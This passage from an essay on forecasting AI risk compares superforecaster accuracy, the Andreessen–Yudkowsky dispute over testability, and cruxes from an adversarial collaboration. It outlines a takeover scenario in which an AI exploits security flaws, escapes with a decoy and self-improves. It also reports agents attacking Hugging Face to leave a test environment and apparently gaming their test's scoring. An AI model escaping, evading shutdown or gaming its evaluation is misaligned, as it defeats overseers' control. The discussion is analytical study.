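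This is fairly good evidence that the superforecasters' habit of expecting little change misled them about the speed of AI progress. Anyone who was calm because they thought powerful AI was far away should now be less calm. But how fast AI improves is a separate question from whether people can align it. Someone can expect extremely rapid progress and still think today's alignment methods will keep up, as many lab researchers presumably do. None of the benchmark questions covered whether a model's good behaviour would last as it became more capable, so the results can't show who was right about that.

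Accuracy was unrelated to long-term beliefs, which is disappointing for anyone who wanted to use track records to choose between experts. This doesn't show that track records are useless, since the forecasts covered only about three years and many were on subjects unrelated to AI.

### Andreessen and Yudkowsky

People can agree on a test only if they agree about which claims are testable. Koçak and colleagues compared Yudkowsky's interview on the Lex Fridman podcast with one that Marc Andreessen, an investor and prominent optimist, gave there a few months later. Andreessen argued that claims about AI destroying humanity make no testable predictions and so amount to religious speculation. He also thought them contradictory, because they describe a machine that is clever enough to destroy the world but could still go wrong because of bugs in its code or blind rule-following.

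In Yudkowsky's scenario, companies train AI on computers connected to the internet. A system that can find security flaws will use them to escape rather than risk alarming people by asking for help, and it may leave a decoy behind. Once on a computer that nobody watches closely, it can improve itself until it is able to kill everyone.

The analysis found that the two men differed on four questions. They disagreed about how likely the catastrophe is and what counts as science because they disagreed about whether such arguments have any testable content and whether the story of the escape makes sense. So their dispute was partly about what kind of claim is worth considering, which helps to explain why evidence does so little to change either camp's views. Barnett and colleagues make the same complaint about testability throughout their essay.

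The analysis has weaknesses. Language models did the comparing, and the two men were answering an interviewer, not each other. Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach doesn't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. The analysis classed the dispute over testability as "factual", though one could also call it a dispute about method.

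Andreessen and Yudkowsky could make progress by dividing the story into steps. People can test whether an AI system will find and exploit security flaws to leave its test environment without being told to. OpenAI's agents did roughly that when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so Andreessen was wrong if he meant that no part of the story could be tested. But those agents didn't go on to improve themselves in secret or try to kill anyone, and their escape is only weak evidence that a later system would do either. Nobody can safely test the final step, in which an AI system tries to kill people.

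### What each side said would change its mind

The participants in the adversarial collaboration named some observations in advance. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down without human help. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated and not just described. If years of progress went by without it, the concerned group would become less worried.

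Otherwise the groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group cared most about questions on alignment and alignment research. The sceptics cared more about whether AI would help to develop lethal technologies and whether anyone would catch it seeking power in harmful ways. A breakthrough in alignment could therefore reassure the concerned group but make little difference to the sceptics, who weren't worried to begin with.

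Even a very good crux may not bring people much closer. The institute expected the answer to one of the strongest cruxes to close the gap by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty. Some more invented numbers show how this can happen. A worried forecaster puts the risk at 20% and is fairly sure that evaluators will find the dangerous abilities. She will go up to 20.5% if they do and down to 18% if they don't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and doubts that evaluators will find them. He will go up to 0.4% if they do and down to 0.05% if they don't. If the evaluators find the abilities, the sceptic will more than triple his estimate, but the gap between the two forecasters will grow slightly, from 19.9 to 20.1 points.

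It can also be hard to tell whether a crux has come true. One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, was confused by the requirement that a system be able to keep itself running. The requirement might mean only that working copies start new ones when someone switches a copy off. Or it might mean that the system can break into secure private computing clusters and operate across them, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers and be much harder than the other requirements.

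The attack on Hugging Face raises the same difficulty. A concerned participant could reasonably call it a demonstration of harmful power-seeking. A sceptic could reply that the agents apparently focused mainly on how their test was scored, and that nobody showed they could copy themselves or resist being shut down. If the participants had agreed in 2023 on whether an attack like this would count, and on how much each would revise their estimates in response, they could now compare those planned revisions with what they actually believe.
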